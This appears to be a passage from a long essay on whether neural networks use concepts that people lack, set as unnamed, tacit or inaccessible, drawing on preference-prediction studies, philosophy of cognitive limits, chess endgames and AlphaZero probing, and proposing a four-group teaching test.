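Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this kind of remainder in a much larger study, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*. They collected 2.8 million texts and 317 million real-life judgements of them, and used these to build 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: software, mathematics, law, academic peer review, journalism, fiction and humour. Some tasks were to predict a gatekeeper's decision, such as whether a conference accepted a paper. Others were to predict experts' selections, such as prizes, or the votes of a whole community, such as upvotes for a joke.

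They treat a preference for a text X as a sum of four parts:

P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + ε(X).

V is the part that a program can check, A is the further part that written criteria can describe, T is the remaining shared preference, and ε is noise and personal taste. Three predictors were trained for each task to estimate these parts. The V predictor receives only the results of programs, such as whether a software change makes a failing test pass. VA also receives a language model's scores for how well the text meets written criteria, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. VAT, the full model, receives the text itself and learns directly from the recorded judgements.

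The measure of success is the AUC, which is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen other text. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share of the predictable preference that written criteria capture is

(AUC(VA) − 0.5) / (AUC(VAT) − 0.5).

One task was to predict upvotes on a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to prompts. VA scored 0.665 and the full model scored 0.792. Measured from a baseline of 0.5, the articulated share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57%, and the other 43% is the articulability gap.

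Such a gap would mean little if the researchers had simply missed some good criteria. They drew on 53,413 criteria from an earlier collection and ran four programs that propose new ones, for example by showing a language model popular and unpopular texts and asking what distinguishes them. To estimate the value of criteria they had not found, they used capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not seen. If nearly every animal in today's trap already carries a tag from an earlier day, few remain uncaught. For criteria, the corresponding bound is

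value not yet found ≤ G · μ / (1 − μ),

where G is the improvement in AUC from the latest round of searching and μ is the proportion of that round's proposals that were new. Suppose a round improves the AUC by 0.006 and a quarter of its proposals are new. Further searching should then add no more than 0.002.

The bound assumes that searches tend to find the most valuable criteria early. Spangher and colleagues checked this by cutting their searches short at 30 points, and the later gains stayed within the bound every time. They also calculated how valuable a single overlooked criterion would have to be to close the gap. In the story task, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and they estimate it would level off at 0.668.

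The gap could also be overestimated because the full model uses clues unrelated to quality, such as the time of day a story was posted. Correcting for 70 such clues lowered the full model's AUC in the story task by about 0.05. This narrowed the gap but did not close it, and the researchers estimated it at 34% to 43% of the shared preference. Better-worded criteria, stronger language models as judges and other ways of combining the scores did not close it either.

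Across whole fields, written criteria captured at least 85% of the shared preference in software, mathematics, journalism and law, and 61% to 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. On individual tasks, they missed up to 26% in mathematics and 28% in software. Criteria such as "misdirection" captured about 85% of the predictable preference for jokes on Reddit, which surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to articulate. Programs could check relatively little of that preference. In mathematics, checks of correctness hardly predicted which answer the asker would accept, while criteria such as a brief and clear argument did better.

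The gap also varied with the source of the judgement. Criteria captured 64% of the predictable preference for prize-winning papers, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. For fiction, experts' best-of lists showed no gap. Across 28 tasks, the gap tended to be larger when more people took part in each judgement (a correlation of 0.46). That would be expected if part of the gap is Collins's collective knowledge, but a correlation across so few tasks is only suggestive.

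What the criteria miss affects which option the model chooses. When the full model and the criteria-based model disagreed about which paper in a group would attract many citations, the full model picked the right one 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. In stories written by language models, the criteria-based model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice.

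### Is the gap tacit knowledge?

Spangher and colleagues say they do not equate the gap with tacit knowledge. The gap is the difference between two kinds of predictor, and they have only ruled out several other explanations for it. They have not shown that it matches anything in a person's head, and they did not separate somatic from collective knowledge.

One reason for this caution is that no expert in any of the fields wrote criteria for the study, whereas Biederman and Shiffrar found their contrast by going through a set of photographs with an expert. Some of the gap could be relational knowledge that similar interviews would bring out. Another reason is that a language model applied the criteria, and a person might apply an instruction such as "prefer the more elegant proof" more successfully. Spangher and colleagues accept that what counts as articulable depends on the judge.

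Two people tried to describe what the texts with large gaps had in common. They often mentioned clear writing, a twist or novelty, but had trouble explaining these qualities further. No attempt to name what was missing, including theirs, closed more than 0.025 of the gap in AUC. "Novel" is an ordinary word, and people in a field may largely agree on which papers are novel. A concept can therefore have a name and still be tacit, if neither the name nor any available description lets a newcomer apply it.

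### Teaching a concept without defining it

People can already use a tacit concept and lack only a definition of it. A feature in a medical image that a model uses but experts have never noticed is not tacit, even if it becomes obvious once someone points it out.

Labelled examples can still convey a tacit concept. Chick sexers reached 95% accuracy in a few months by sorting birds and learning which ones they had got wrong. The full model in Spangher and colleagues' study had no definition of a good story, but it learned from recorded judgements what 144 criteria had failed to capture. A designer can do the same for a concept layer by having experts label cases for a concept they cannot define.

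Unlike definitions, examples never completely settle what the teacher means. Polanyi observed that someone who explains a word by pointing at instances leaves a gap, which the learner has to bridge by an intelligent effort. The learner may bridge it wrongly. Collins gives the example of the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people would continue with 10, but which also begins a cheer that goes on "who do we appreciate?". A model that learns from upvoted stories may similarly learn what time of day people post. Teachers can reduce the risk by choosing examples that separate the intended concept from those likely to be mistaken for it, and by testing learners on new cases.

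Sometimes experts also need to compare examples with one another. Spangher and colleagues cite research on food-safety inspectors, who disagreed 60% of the time when they applied the same written code to identical conditions. Having inspectors review each other's work reduced the disagreement, but adding rules did not. If experts haven't reached this kind of agreement, a model trained on their labels may learn a mixture of different concepts. Even good labels for collective knowledge can become outdated, because the group that decides what counts as original or funny keeps changing its mind.

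## Could there be structure that no human can grasp?

Examples can convey a tacit concept, but neither examples nor definitions could convey an inaccessible structure. Philosophers debated whether such structures exist long before anyone asked the question about AI systems, and most of them had permanent limits on human understanding in mind. Psychologists have measured more modest limits on how much a person can take in within seconds or minutes, and these probably matter more for a concept layer.

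### Minds with built-in limits

In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn used the term "cognitive closure" for cases where a type of mind could never grasp a property because of the ways it forms concepts. Monkeys, for example, presumably can't grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons are still real. McGinn sees no reason why human minds should be able to grasp everything real either.

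McGinn illustrates this with an imagined mind that forms ideas only by copying what its senses present. It could never form the concept of an atom, so it could never understand anything that only atoms explain, though it might still notice that something needed explaining. McGinn thinks people are in the same position when they wonder how the brain produces consciousness. Looking inward reveals experiences but not how they depend on the brain. A complete theory of consciousness would also have to cover bats. Anyone who understood it would apparently know what echolocation is like for a bat, and McGinn thinks humans cannot conceive of that.

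Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, argued that every mind must be unable to grasp some truths about the world, a condition he called epistemic boundedness. As Vlerick (2014) sets out the argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, every mind has some built-in structure, since unstructured things such as bricks have no beliefs. This structure restricts which thoughts the mind can have, so some truths must lie outside its range.

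Vlerick accepts the restriction but rejects the conclusion, because different thoughts can be about the same thing. One creature might locate a point in space by coordinates, and another by zooming in through smaller and smaller frames. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can locate the same point equally precisely. Similarly, a network might encode a regularity in a form that no person could use, while people capture the same regularity in their own terms. Vlerick accepts that some things may be beyond human reach, but denies that this follows merely from minds having limits.

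*Nagel on Conceivability* (Edward, 2009) examines Thomas Nagel's argument that there might be things humans can't understand. Some people have a mental age of nine all their lives and will never understand certain truths that other adults can. If there were beings whose minds surpassed those of ordinary adults by just as much, they might understand things that ordinary adults never could. The comparison makes it easy to believe that ordinary adults have such limits, but it gives no example of one.

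### Could people recognise a concept they cannot translate?

Donald Davidson thought the idea of a completely foreign set of concepts makes no sense. If some group had one, its beliefs would have to be "largely true but not translatable" (quoted by Edward). Davidson draws on the logician Alfred Tarski to argue that nobody understands truth in a language independently of translation. A Tarski-style theory of truth produces statements such as "'Schnee ist weiß' is true if and only if snow is white", whose second half translates the first. If nobody could ever translate a group's sounds, there would be nothing to write in the second half, and so no reason to think the sounds expressed truths.

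Nagel replies that if the nine-year-olds reasoned as Davidson does, they would wrongly conclude that no truths lie beyond them. Edward finds this reply incomplete because it shows why Davidson's conclusion is hard to believe but not where the argument from Tarski goes wrong.

In Edward's own example, a child who knows how to play chess is watching a game. One player resigns because the other can force checkmate in four moves. The players explain how and demonstrate it on the board, but the child cannot follow, and further tests show that the child will only ever understand simpler cases. Yet the explanation uses only concepts the child already has, such as a king and a move. So even if Davidson is right that every truth can be expressed in our language, there might still be truths we could never understand.

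Edward does not say what about the child's mind causes the problem. An obvious candidate is a size barrier, where someone cannot follow something because it has too many parts, even though each part is familiar.

With an AI system, people also have some evidence that does not depend on translation. If the system keeps making correct predictions in new cases, it must be using some regularity, whether or not anyone can describe it. People could therefore have good reason to suspect that the system uses structure that no human can grasp.

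### Representing something without being able to picture it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, think McGinn confuses being unable to produce a true theory of something with being unable to find that theory intuitive. Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth, was easy to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics predicts experiments very accurately, although most people cannot make sense of a particle that is in two places at once. McGinn's evidence about consciousness, such as how one's head spins when thinking about it, shows only that a true theory might not be intuitive.

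*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) gives another example, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Probably nobody can picture one as easily as a cube, but mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners and 32 edges, and what it looks like projected into three dimensions. People can learn to reason about a tesseract correctly, so its structure is not inaccessible to them.

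Intuition still matters in practice. A radiologist with a minute for each X-ray has no time to derive what an unintuitive concept implies. But intuition can improve with experience. Boudry and colleagues note that experts in quantum physics can often tell that a conclusion is wrong, even if they can't always say how. This ability resembles a tacit concept, and the physicists acquired it by working with equations that once meant little to them.

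### Thinking with tools and other people

McGinn and Fodor focus on what a mind can do by itself. Boudry and colleagues object that scientists rarely rely on their minds alone. Instruments convert ultraviolet light and ultrasound into something people can see or hear. Writing extends memory, and mathematical models on computers let people study a climate that nobody could simulate in their head. The scientific community as a whole understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, though probably no single scientist does.

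Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists visiting the earth 40,000 years ago. The aliens might have concluded that humans, being adapted to slow speeds and weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. Human biology has changed little since then, yet physicists now have a theory of curved space-time. Philosophers have also underestimated what humans can understand. John Locke thought we could never have a true science of matter, a view McGinn concedes now looks wrong. According to Vlerick, Kant argued that people could conceive of space and time only as independent and absolute, which would have made relativity unthinkable.

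McGinn might reply that tools only add processing power, whereas understanding consciousness requires a kind of thinking humans lack. Vlerick answers that tools change how people think as well as how much they can process, as mathematics did for Einstein. Boudry and colleagues expect any limit to be gradual, with each advance harder than the last but no point at which progress becomes impossible. In their view, anyone who claims something is a permanent mystery must show that no possible combination of tools would help.

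Nobody could show that a structure will always be beyond human grasp, because nobody knows what tools people will invent. But this doesn't prove that there are no permanent mysteries, and Vlerick and Boudry concede in a footnote that they have not ruled them out. People can still test whether something stays out of reach within stated limits of time and tools.

Whether a concept is inaccessible also depends on what counts as a tool. Vlerick discusses a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife. The man can then sort the objects correctly, but Vlerick doubts that he has acquired a new concept. If asking someone else counted as grasping a concept, nothing a machine can compute would be inaccessible, since people could ask the machine. A fair test would therefore allow paper, instruments and colleagues, but not the system whose concept is in question. The man also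 cannot tell when his wife is wrong, and a concept layer requires people to notice errors.

### How many things people can relate at once

Some limits of the unaided mind are easier to measure. In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) gave 30 academics and graduate students bar graphs of made-up data and asked them to choose the matching description. In a two-way interaction, for example, people might prefer fresh cakes to frozen ones, and this preference might be stronger for carrot cake than for chocolate. In a three-way interaction, the size of that difference between carrot and chocolate depends on a third variable, such as whether the cakes have icing. Such problems are hard to break into smaller ones because the answer depends on all the variables together.

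People were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions between variables than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with five-way interactions. Halford and colleagues concluded that four variables are about the limit. In the main comparisons, they kept the amount of text and the number of bars as constant as possible, so the difficulty came mainly from the relations between variables. The University of Queensland (2005) reported that confidence fell too, and warned that workers may simplify a task that has too many variables. Someone checking a model's concepts might do the same, and judge each value separately when the answer depends on how the values combine.

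Working memory has a similar limit, which *The Magical Mystery Four* puts at three to five meaningful items for young adults. But a single item can contain a lot. An experienced chess player can remember a castled king and the pawns in front of it as one item. The mathematicians who studied knots combined three geometric measurements into one, the natural slope, which left them with fewer things to relate. A good new concept can therefore bring a problem within the limit. Tools can also help, since someone with a pencil could calculate a five-way interaction as the difference between two four-way ones.

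### Which categories are hard to learn?

*Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) measured how the logic of a category affects how hard it is to learn. People saw pictures of amoebas that differed in three or four yes-or-no features, such as whether the nucleus was large or small. A screen showed every possible amoeba for 10 to 20 seconds, sorted into members and non-members of a species. People then classified the amoebas from memory. Feldman tested 41 types of category.

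One can write any such category as a formula with "and", "or" and "not". The category's Boolean complexity is the number of times features appear in the shortest such formula. For example, "large and shaded, or large and unshaded" shortens to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and shaded, or small and unshaded" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4.

Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Six of the types had three features and four members, and their shortest formulas had lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. These lengths match the order of difficulty that psychologists had found for the six types decades earlier. Across all 41 types, complexity and whether the smaller group was the one labelled as members together explained about half of the variation in performance. The rest must have come from something else, such as the strategies people used.

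In *The logic of human learning*, Chater (2000) called the result important but asked how far it would extend beyond categories of this kind. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) tested a wide range of two-dimensional categories, some highly irregular, and again found that the length of a category's description affected how well people learned it.

The length of a description depends on the vocabulary it uses. The hardest of the six types, with a complexity of 10, consists of the amoebas that have an even number of the three features, meaning none or two. Anyone with the concept of an even number can state this rule in a few words. Everyone in the experiment presumably had that concept, but they still found the category hard to learn in 20 seconds. So when people fail to learn a category from examples, there may still be a short explanation that nobody has given them.

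### Counting the possible concepts

For most possible categories, no short explanation exists in any vocabulary. With n yes-or-no features there are 2^n possible objects. If a concept is any way of answering yes or no for each object, the number of possible concepts is

2^(2^n).

Three features allow 8 objects and 256 concepts, and four allow 16 objects and 65,536 concepts. Twenty features allow 1,048,576 objects, and the number of concepts has more than 300,000 digits.

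With N objects there are 2^N possible concepts, and picking out one of them takes N bits, one per object to record whether the concept includes it. A different code can shorten the descriptions of some concepts, but not of many. There are fewer than 2^(N − 10) bit strings more than ten bits shorter than N, so fewer than one concept in a thousand can have its description shortened by more than ten bits. Twenty binary features distinguish about a million objects, so a typical concept over them needs about a million bits, or about 130,000 characters of plain text. A formula that listed the concept's members would mention features about ten million times.

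Almost all possible concepts are therefore too complicated for anyone to remember, and an X-ray has far more than twenty pixels. So it may seem nearly certain that powerful networks use concepts nobody could grasp.

However, a network cannot learn a typical concept from limited data either. The answers in a typical concept are like separate coin tosses, so knowing the answers for some objects doesn't help predict the others. A network trained on 50,000 labelled examples could memorise those answers, but it would do no better than chance on the remaining million or so. If a network does better than chance on new cases, the concept it has learned must have some regularity.

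That regularity may still be too complicated for a person to grasp. Each yes-or-no label supplies at most one bit, so 50,000 labels can supply at most 50,000 bits, about a page or two of dense text. A hundred million labels could supply up to a shelf of books. A large network can store this much in its weights and add up thousands of weak clues at once. A person can relate only about four things at a time, so they would have to group the clues, and there might be no way to do that. Changes to an image that are too slight for people to notice can make a network misclassify it, and these adversarial examples may be a sign that networks use such clues. But counting bits cannot show whether any real task depends on them.

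### Perfect chess and the human window

Chess endings show that a regularity can be simple to state but too much for a person to use. A tablebase lists every position with a given set of pieces, and whether each is a win, a draw or a loss with perfect play. A computer builds it backwards, starting with all the checkmates. It then finds the positions where one move gives checkmate, then those where every move by the defender leads to one of these, and so on until it finds no more. A player with the table can play perfectly by looking up every move.

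Two kings, two bishops and a knight can stand on the board in about 915 million ways (64 × 63 × 62 × 61 × 60), including duplicates and illegal positions. Nobody could memorise such a table, but the program that builds it needs only the rules of chess and the procedure above. A few pages of code therefore describe perfect play completely, which makes it very simple in the sense of the counting argument. People cannot use that description because working through it by hand would take many lifetimes.

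The AI pioneer Donald Michie called the region between these extremes the "human window". *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, by van Emden and Vellino, relates the idea to the trade-off between memory and calculation in chess endings. Looking moves up in a table takes a lot of memory and hardly any calculation, while working them out from the rules takes little memory and a lot of calculation. People need a method that is moderate in both, such as learning a few dozen patterns and looking some moves ahead.

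Experts have found such methods for some chess endings. When two knights play against a bishop or another knight, a player can use rules about mating patterns to identify the positions that might be won, without looking ahead. In the 1990s the grandmaster John Nunn published three books that used computer results to analyse more than twenty endings, and he was confident that explanations people could follow would keep appearing.

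The chess ending of two bishops against a knight proved harder. Players had long believed that the side with the knight could draw from a certain defensive position. In 1983 a tablebase by the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that the bishops nearly always win, though it can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a specialist in chess endings, later studied the ending at length using the tablebase but only partly mastered it. There may be no compact method for this ending, or there may be one that a single expert did not find in the time available.

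Wins and draws are also a crude measure of how much someone has learned. In *Deeper model endgame analysis*, Andrist and Haworth simulated the same ending with imperfect players of varying skill, who choose moves from the table partly at random. Comparing a student with these players could reveal partial progress that wins and draws don't show.

Even a student who made no progress could check any single winning move. For every reply, the table gives another move that brings the win closer, and each step uses only the familiar rules of chess. It is harder to see why dozens of these steps lead to a win, and the long proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 may be hard to follow for the same reason.

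A size barrier of this kind may not be permanent. In endings with a king and pawn against a king, players use a concept called the opposition, which describes which king must give way when the two face each other. It often lets them see the result without calculating every move. If someone found a similar concept for two bishops against a knight, that would show the ending had been hard partly because players lacked the concept.

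## How can one test which kind of gap a machine concept represents?

When an expert fails to master something, such as the chess ending of two bishops against a knight, the obstacle may be the concept, the teaching or the time available. One way to find out which is to teach a machine's concept in several ways and record which work.

In 1988, Donald Michie, who introduced the human window, proposed a scale for judging learning programs partly by what people gain from them. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains, a weak learner uses data to get better at its task. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols, and an ultra-strong learner communicates it in a form that people can use. To pass the hardest test, a machine must teach people to solve problems they could not solve before.

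### Four measurements

Methods from several studies combine into a four-part test, although the combination is a proposal and not an established procedure. The model supplies the correct answers: for any new image or chess position, researchers can compute the concept's value and see whether a person predicts it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* suggests measuring understanding in this way. Four groups of similar people then take the same quiz on new cases:

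- (a) people who have had no teaching
- (b) people who have read a description of limited length
- (c) people who have studied labelled examples
- (d) people who have heard an explanation from someone who learned the concept.

The groups have to be separate because nobody can unlearn a concept before trying the next kind of teaching.

People who have not been taught a concept still need some hint of what to look for. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used an odd-one-out task to study features in a small language model. The features were found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's activations into many simpler signals. Each question showed five short texts, four that activated the feature and one that did not, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers answered the questions themselves and averaged 65% across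 56 features. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

Paulo and Belrose count a feature as understandable if people can tell which texts activate it, even if nobody can sum it up in words. A high score on this test therefore does not show whether people have a word for the feature. To find out, one can ask them to name it and measure how often they agree on a name, as Majid and Burenhult did with smells.

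The description needs a length limit because a long enough one could list the answers. It does not need a special word for the concept. According to *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), most human categories have no name, and people convey them with improvised phrases such as "things that are bigger than a breadbox". Readers must know from experience what the words refer to, so a radiologist may learn the concept from a page that a novice cannot follow.

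A good description also has to help people classify new cases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method that describes a network's internal state in English and then checks the description by reconstructing the state from it. A description can pass this check if it identifies the state, as a shelf mark identifies a library book, even if it doesn't explain what the state does.

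Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, measure the benefit of an explanation as

E = C_explained − C_unaided,

where C is average accuracy on new cases and the unaided group studies the same examples without the explanation. E can be negative. When they taught people a disguised version of noughts and crosses, explanations that were too complex left people playing significantly worse than those who had worked from examples alone.

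If one group studies labelled examples, a control group should study the same number of unrelated ones, since any practice may help. Schut and colleagues included such a control when they taught chess concepts to another network.

In the last group, the teacher should talk with the learner, using words alone. Unlike written text, a conversation lets the teacher answer questions and adapt to the learner. If the teacher could also point at examples, it would be unclear whether the words or the examples had helped. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) found that demonstration holds up better than explanation when teacher and learner perceive things differently.

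### A strategy that people learned from machines

The experiment closest to this last measurement used demonstrations instead of words. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had people make ten moves through a network whose links gained or lost them points. Always taking the largest immediate gain earned at most 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses of 50 points to reach links worth 400, and it earned up to 2,650.

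The researchers arranged 1,155 people in populations of five generations, and players in each generation after the first watched replays from the one before. In the 15 populations that contained only people, one of 600 players discovered the strategy. In the other 15, machine players that had already learned it took three of the eight places in the first generation. In nine of these, at least one person in every later generation used the strategy, although those generations included no machines.

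When asked how they played, about 30% to 50% of the people in each later generation of the mixed populations described the strategy in writing. They did not pass these descriptions on, so the experiment does not show how well they would have taught anyone the strategy. But the strategy fits in a sentence and people already understand investment, so it may have been a familiar concept that hardly anyone thought to apply. A discovery rate of one in 600 is therefore weak evidence about whether people can grasp something once they see it.

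### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a network predicts knee replacements from X-rays, and researchers suspect that four of its features are concepts people lack. For each feature, they divide 120 medical students into four groups of 30. Each quiz question shows four X-rays in which the feature is strong and asks which of two new ones belongs with them, so a student who guesses would average 50% correct. The numbers in this table are invented.

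| Invented share of correct answers | (a) Untaught | (b) One-page description | (c) 500 labelled examples | (d) Trained student's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone texture | 55% | 88% | 85% | 90% |
| Look of the whole joint | 53% | 58% | 86% | 61% |
| Shape of a shadow | 52% | 56% | 87% | 84% |
| Relation among brightness values | 50% | 51% | 51% | Nobody able to teach |

The bone texture can be taught with a page of text, so it is an unnamed concept if it has no established term. The look of the whole joint is tacit, because students learn it from examples but learn little from the page or from a trained student's explanation. The shape of the shadow is only unnamed. Students learned it from examples and not from the page, but trained students could then explain it to others, which shows that the page was poorly written. No student learned the relation among brightness values, so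 none could explain it. It is inaccessible to these students with one page, 500 examples and the time they had.

Experienced radiologists, too, should take the quiz without being taught the concept first. If they scored 85% on the look of the whole joint, they would already have the concept.

People can also learn some concepts from a description when they can't learn them from examples, as with the even-number rule for Feldman's amoebas. Such a concept is unnamed rather than tacit, even if it is very hard to learn by looking.

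A group's average score can be low even if one student has learned the relation. Someone who guesses on 100 questions will score 50, give or take about 5, and the best of 30 guessers will typically score about 60. A student who scores 60% on the brightness relation may therefore have been lucky, so the researchers should test that student again on new X-rays. Another high score would suggest that the structure is learnable, and the student could then teach the last group.

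Luck also matters when researchers test many features. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structures, 61 of 141 features beat chance on an odd-one-out task by the usual statistical standard, but luck alone could account for about seven. The study's main results use a stricter standard, an accuracy of at least 50% where guessing gives 20%.

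### What a success or a failure proves

Failed attempts to learn a concept, however many, can't prove that people are unable to learn it, because the next learner, teacher or tool might succeed, and one person's success would prove that people can. For example, chick sexers had worked for decades without being able to explain their skill when two psychologists put much of it on a single sheet of paper.

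Teaching can fail even when the concept is simple. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) taught people to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the test that rules out about half of the possible locations. They analysed results from 144 people. One group practised with feedback, a second also read explanations written by language models, and a third read short explanations by experts.

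Neither text made a significant difference overall. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, those given the experts' text did significantly better on circuits than the other two groups. The longer machine-written text did not help these 56 people, although language models had rated it highly. These subgroup results come from an exploratory analysis, so they need confirmation. The phrase "rule out half the possibilities" describes the strategy well, so the failure of the machine-written text does not show that the strategy is impossible to describe.

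People may score well by relying on something that usually accompanies the concept, so the quiz should include cases where only one of the two is present. Even then, a high score shows only that people can follow the regularity, which they may represent quite differently from the network.

When many people have tried to describe a concept and new attempts only repeat old ideas, it is less likely that a good description remains to be found. Spangher and colleagues used similar reasoning to estimate the value of criteria they had missed. A claim that a concept is inaccessible should therefore state who tried to learn it, how they were taught, how long they had and what tools they could use.

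A concept can move from one kind of gap to another. Better notation can shorten a long description. According to *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022), even the order of lessons may affect what people understand. People can also lose a concept after learning it. In six of the 15 populations that began with machine players, people learned the winning strategy but later generations lost it.

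### Ruling out the look-alikes

Testing people is slow, so researchers should first check whether they have found a new concept, since several other things can look like one.

The analysis may have found a direction, meaning a weighted mixture of activations, that the model contains but does not use. To check, researchers can strengthen it and see whether the output changes as expected. Schut and colleagues do this by replacing the activations z with

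z′ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖ / ‖v‖)v,

where v is the concept's direction, α and β control the size of the push, and the fraction adjusts v to the overall size of z. They tried it on chess puzzles that each called for a known strategic idea. Strengthening the direction for that idea could make the program choose a correct move more often. A push of equal size in a random direction is a useful comparison, because any large disturbance may change the output.

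A second possibility is a confounded signal, which correlates with the right answer only in a particular dataset. For example, an X-ray network might recognise which hospital took an image, which would help if one hospital treats sicker patients. One can check for this using new data in which the signal no longer correlates with the answer.

*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a similar check on six familiar chess concepts. The researchers trained probes, which are small models that read a concept from a network's activations, on ordinary chess positions. The probes were less accurate on positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, so part of what they had learned was apparently tied to standard arrangements. For several concepts, probes trained only on Chess960 were even less accurate, which suggests that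 the network itself represents these concepts less clearly in unfamiliar positions.

The candidate may also consist of familiar concepts with unfamiliar weights. Schut and colleagues suspect that this explains some of AlphaZero's play, since the program cares less than people do about the value of the pieces and more about space and activity. To check, researchers can score each case on familiar concepts c₁ to c_k and fit a formula such as

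v(x) ≈ w₁c₁(x) + w₂c₂(x) + … + w_k c_k(x),

where v(x) is the candidate's value in case x and the w's are weights. If a short formula predicts the value accurately in new cases, people already have all the ingredients. With enough terms a formula can fit almost anything, so its length matters. The combination may still deserve a name, as the natural slope of a knot did.

Deeper search can look like a new concept too, because a chess program may find a surprising move by examining thousands of continuations. Researchers can switch off the search and see whether the network still ranks the move first. They can also give an older program, built on human chess knowledge, more time to search. If it starts choosing the same moves in the same kinds of position, calculation is enough to explain them. A useful concept could still exist, since people might find a shortcut that replaces some of the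 calculation, but the surprising moves are no longer evidence that the network has one.

### When size is the obstacle

A concept that is hard to grasp only because it has many parts is the kind most easily confused with one whose structure is inaccessible to humans. In pilot studies, Brinkmann and colleagues found that strategies requiring long, exact sequences of moves were too complex for people to learn and pass on, even though each move was as simple as any other in the game.

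In their work on noughts and crosses, Ai and colleagues turned Michie's human window into two measurable conditions. They predict that an explanation does harm if learning it means searching through more possible rules than people can manage. They also predict that an explanation brings no benefit if applying the rule takes as much mental work as solving the problem without it. They estimate this work by counting the symbols a person would have to process. A noughts-and-crosses board counts as 10 symbols, one for each square and one for the board itself.

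A new concept can reduce the number of steps a person has to work through. One learning program for noughts and crosses had the concept of a "pair", which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. A player can win in two moves by making a move that creates two pairs and leaves the opponent with none. Someone without the concept has to work through the opponent's replies one at a time.

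To check for a size barrier, researchers can teach and test each part separately, then give people pencil and paper, a computer to keep track of the parts, and more time. If people understand the parts and do better with these aids, size was at least some of the problem. Researchers can also start with a simpler version of the structure and add parts gradually. Since people can relate only about four variables at once, accuracy should fall as the number of connected parts grows. If people fail even on the smallest version with every aid, size is a poor explanation.

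A concept whose size makes it hard to grasp may count as inaccessible under strict limits, such as one minute without paper, but not under looser ones. Researchers who report inaccessible structure should therefore also test people with generous time and tools. Otherwise they may have measured only how much a person can keep in mind.

### Are there really three kinds?

One can object that unnamed, tacit and inaccessible concepts lie on a continuum. A two-page description might have raised the invented score for the look of the whole joint from 58% to 65%, and a third page might have raised it further. No score separates a tacit concept from an unnamed one. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* accepts a similar point about human and machine concepts. A model's concept of a good answer is partly human, because people trained and prompted it.

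A single concept can also represent more than one kind of gap. In chick sexing, a short rule covers most chicks, but sexers learn the rare types from examples. There may be other differences between male and female chicks that nobody has learned to see.

The objection is right about the boundaries, but the test still measures three quantities: how much words can teach, how much examples add, and how much remains after both. For the look of the whole joint, the best explanation in words raised the score by 8 points, from 53% to 61%. Examples raised it another 25 points, to 86%, which left 14 points to a perfect score. For the bone texture, the figures are 35, 0 and 10, and for the relation among brightness values they are 1, 0 and 49. The remainder includes points lost to ordinary carelessness, since people rarely score 100% on a long quiz.

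These quantities can change independently. A better description might recover some of the 25 points that examples added for the look of the whole joint, but it would not necessarily reduce the remaining 14. "Tacit" is a convenient label for a concept that people learn mostly from examples, but in borderline cases the three figures are more informative.

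## What did superhuman chess and Go systems show?

Few researchers have tried to teach people concepts taken from a superhuman system. The best-known attempt used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Any concepts it shares with human players must therefore come from chess itself rather than from human games. AlphaZero's neural network estimates who is likely to win from a given position and which moves are promising. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations and choose a move.

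### Familiar concepts in a self-taught network

Much of what AlphaZero learned was familiar to human players. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched AlphaZero's network for more than 100 human concepts, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a probe for each concept on 50,000 to 100,000 positions from human games. The probes could read many of the concepts from the network after training but not before. The piece values implied by the network's estimates were also close to those that beginners learn.

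The match between AlphaZero's activations and human chess concepts was incomplete. As AlphaZero got stronger, one conventional measure of threats became harder to read from its activations. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to split the activations into components, but could not explain most of the components in the later layers. An unexplained component could be a new concept, a familiar one in an awkward form, or nothing useful.

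Some of AlphaZero's preferences were accidents of training. In a popular opening called the Ruy Lopez, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero's network four times. Each of the four resulting networks gave one reply a probability of more than 85%, but two favored one reply and two favored the other. A strong machine preference is therefore not always a sign of an insight that people lack.

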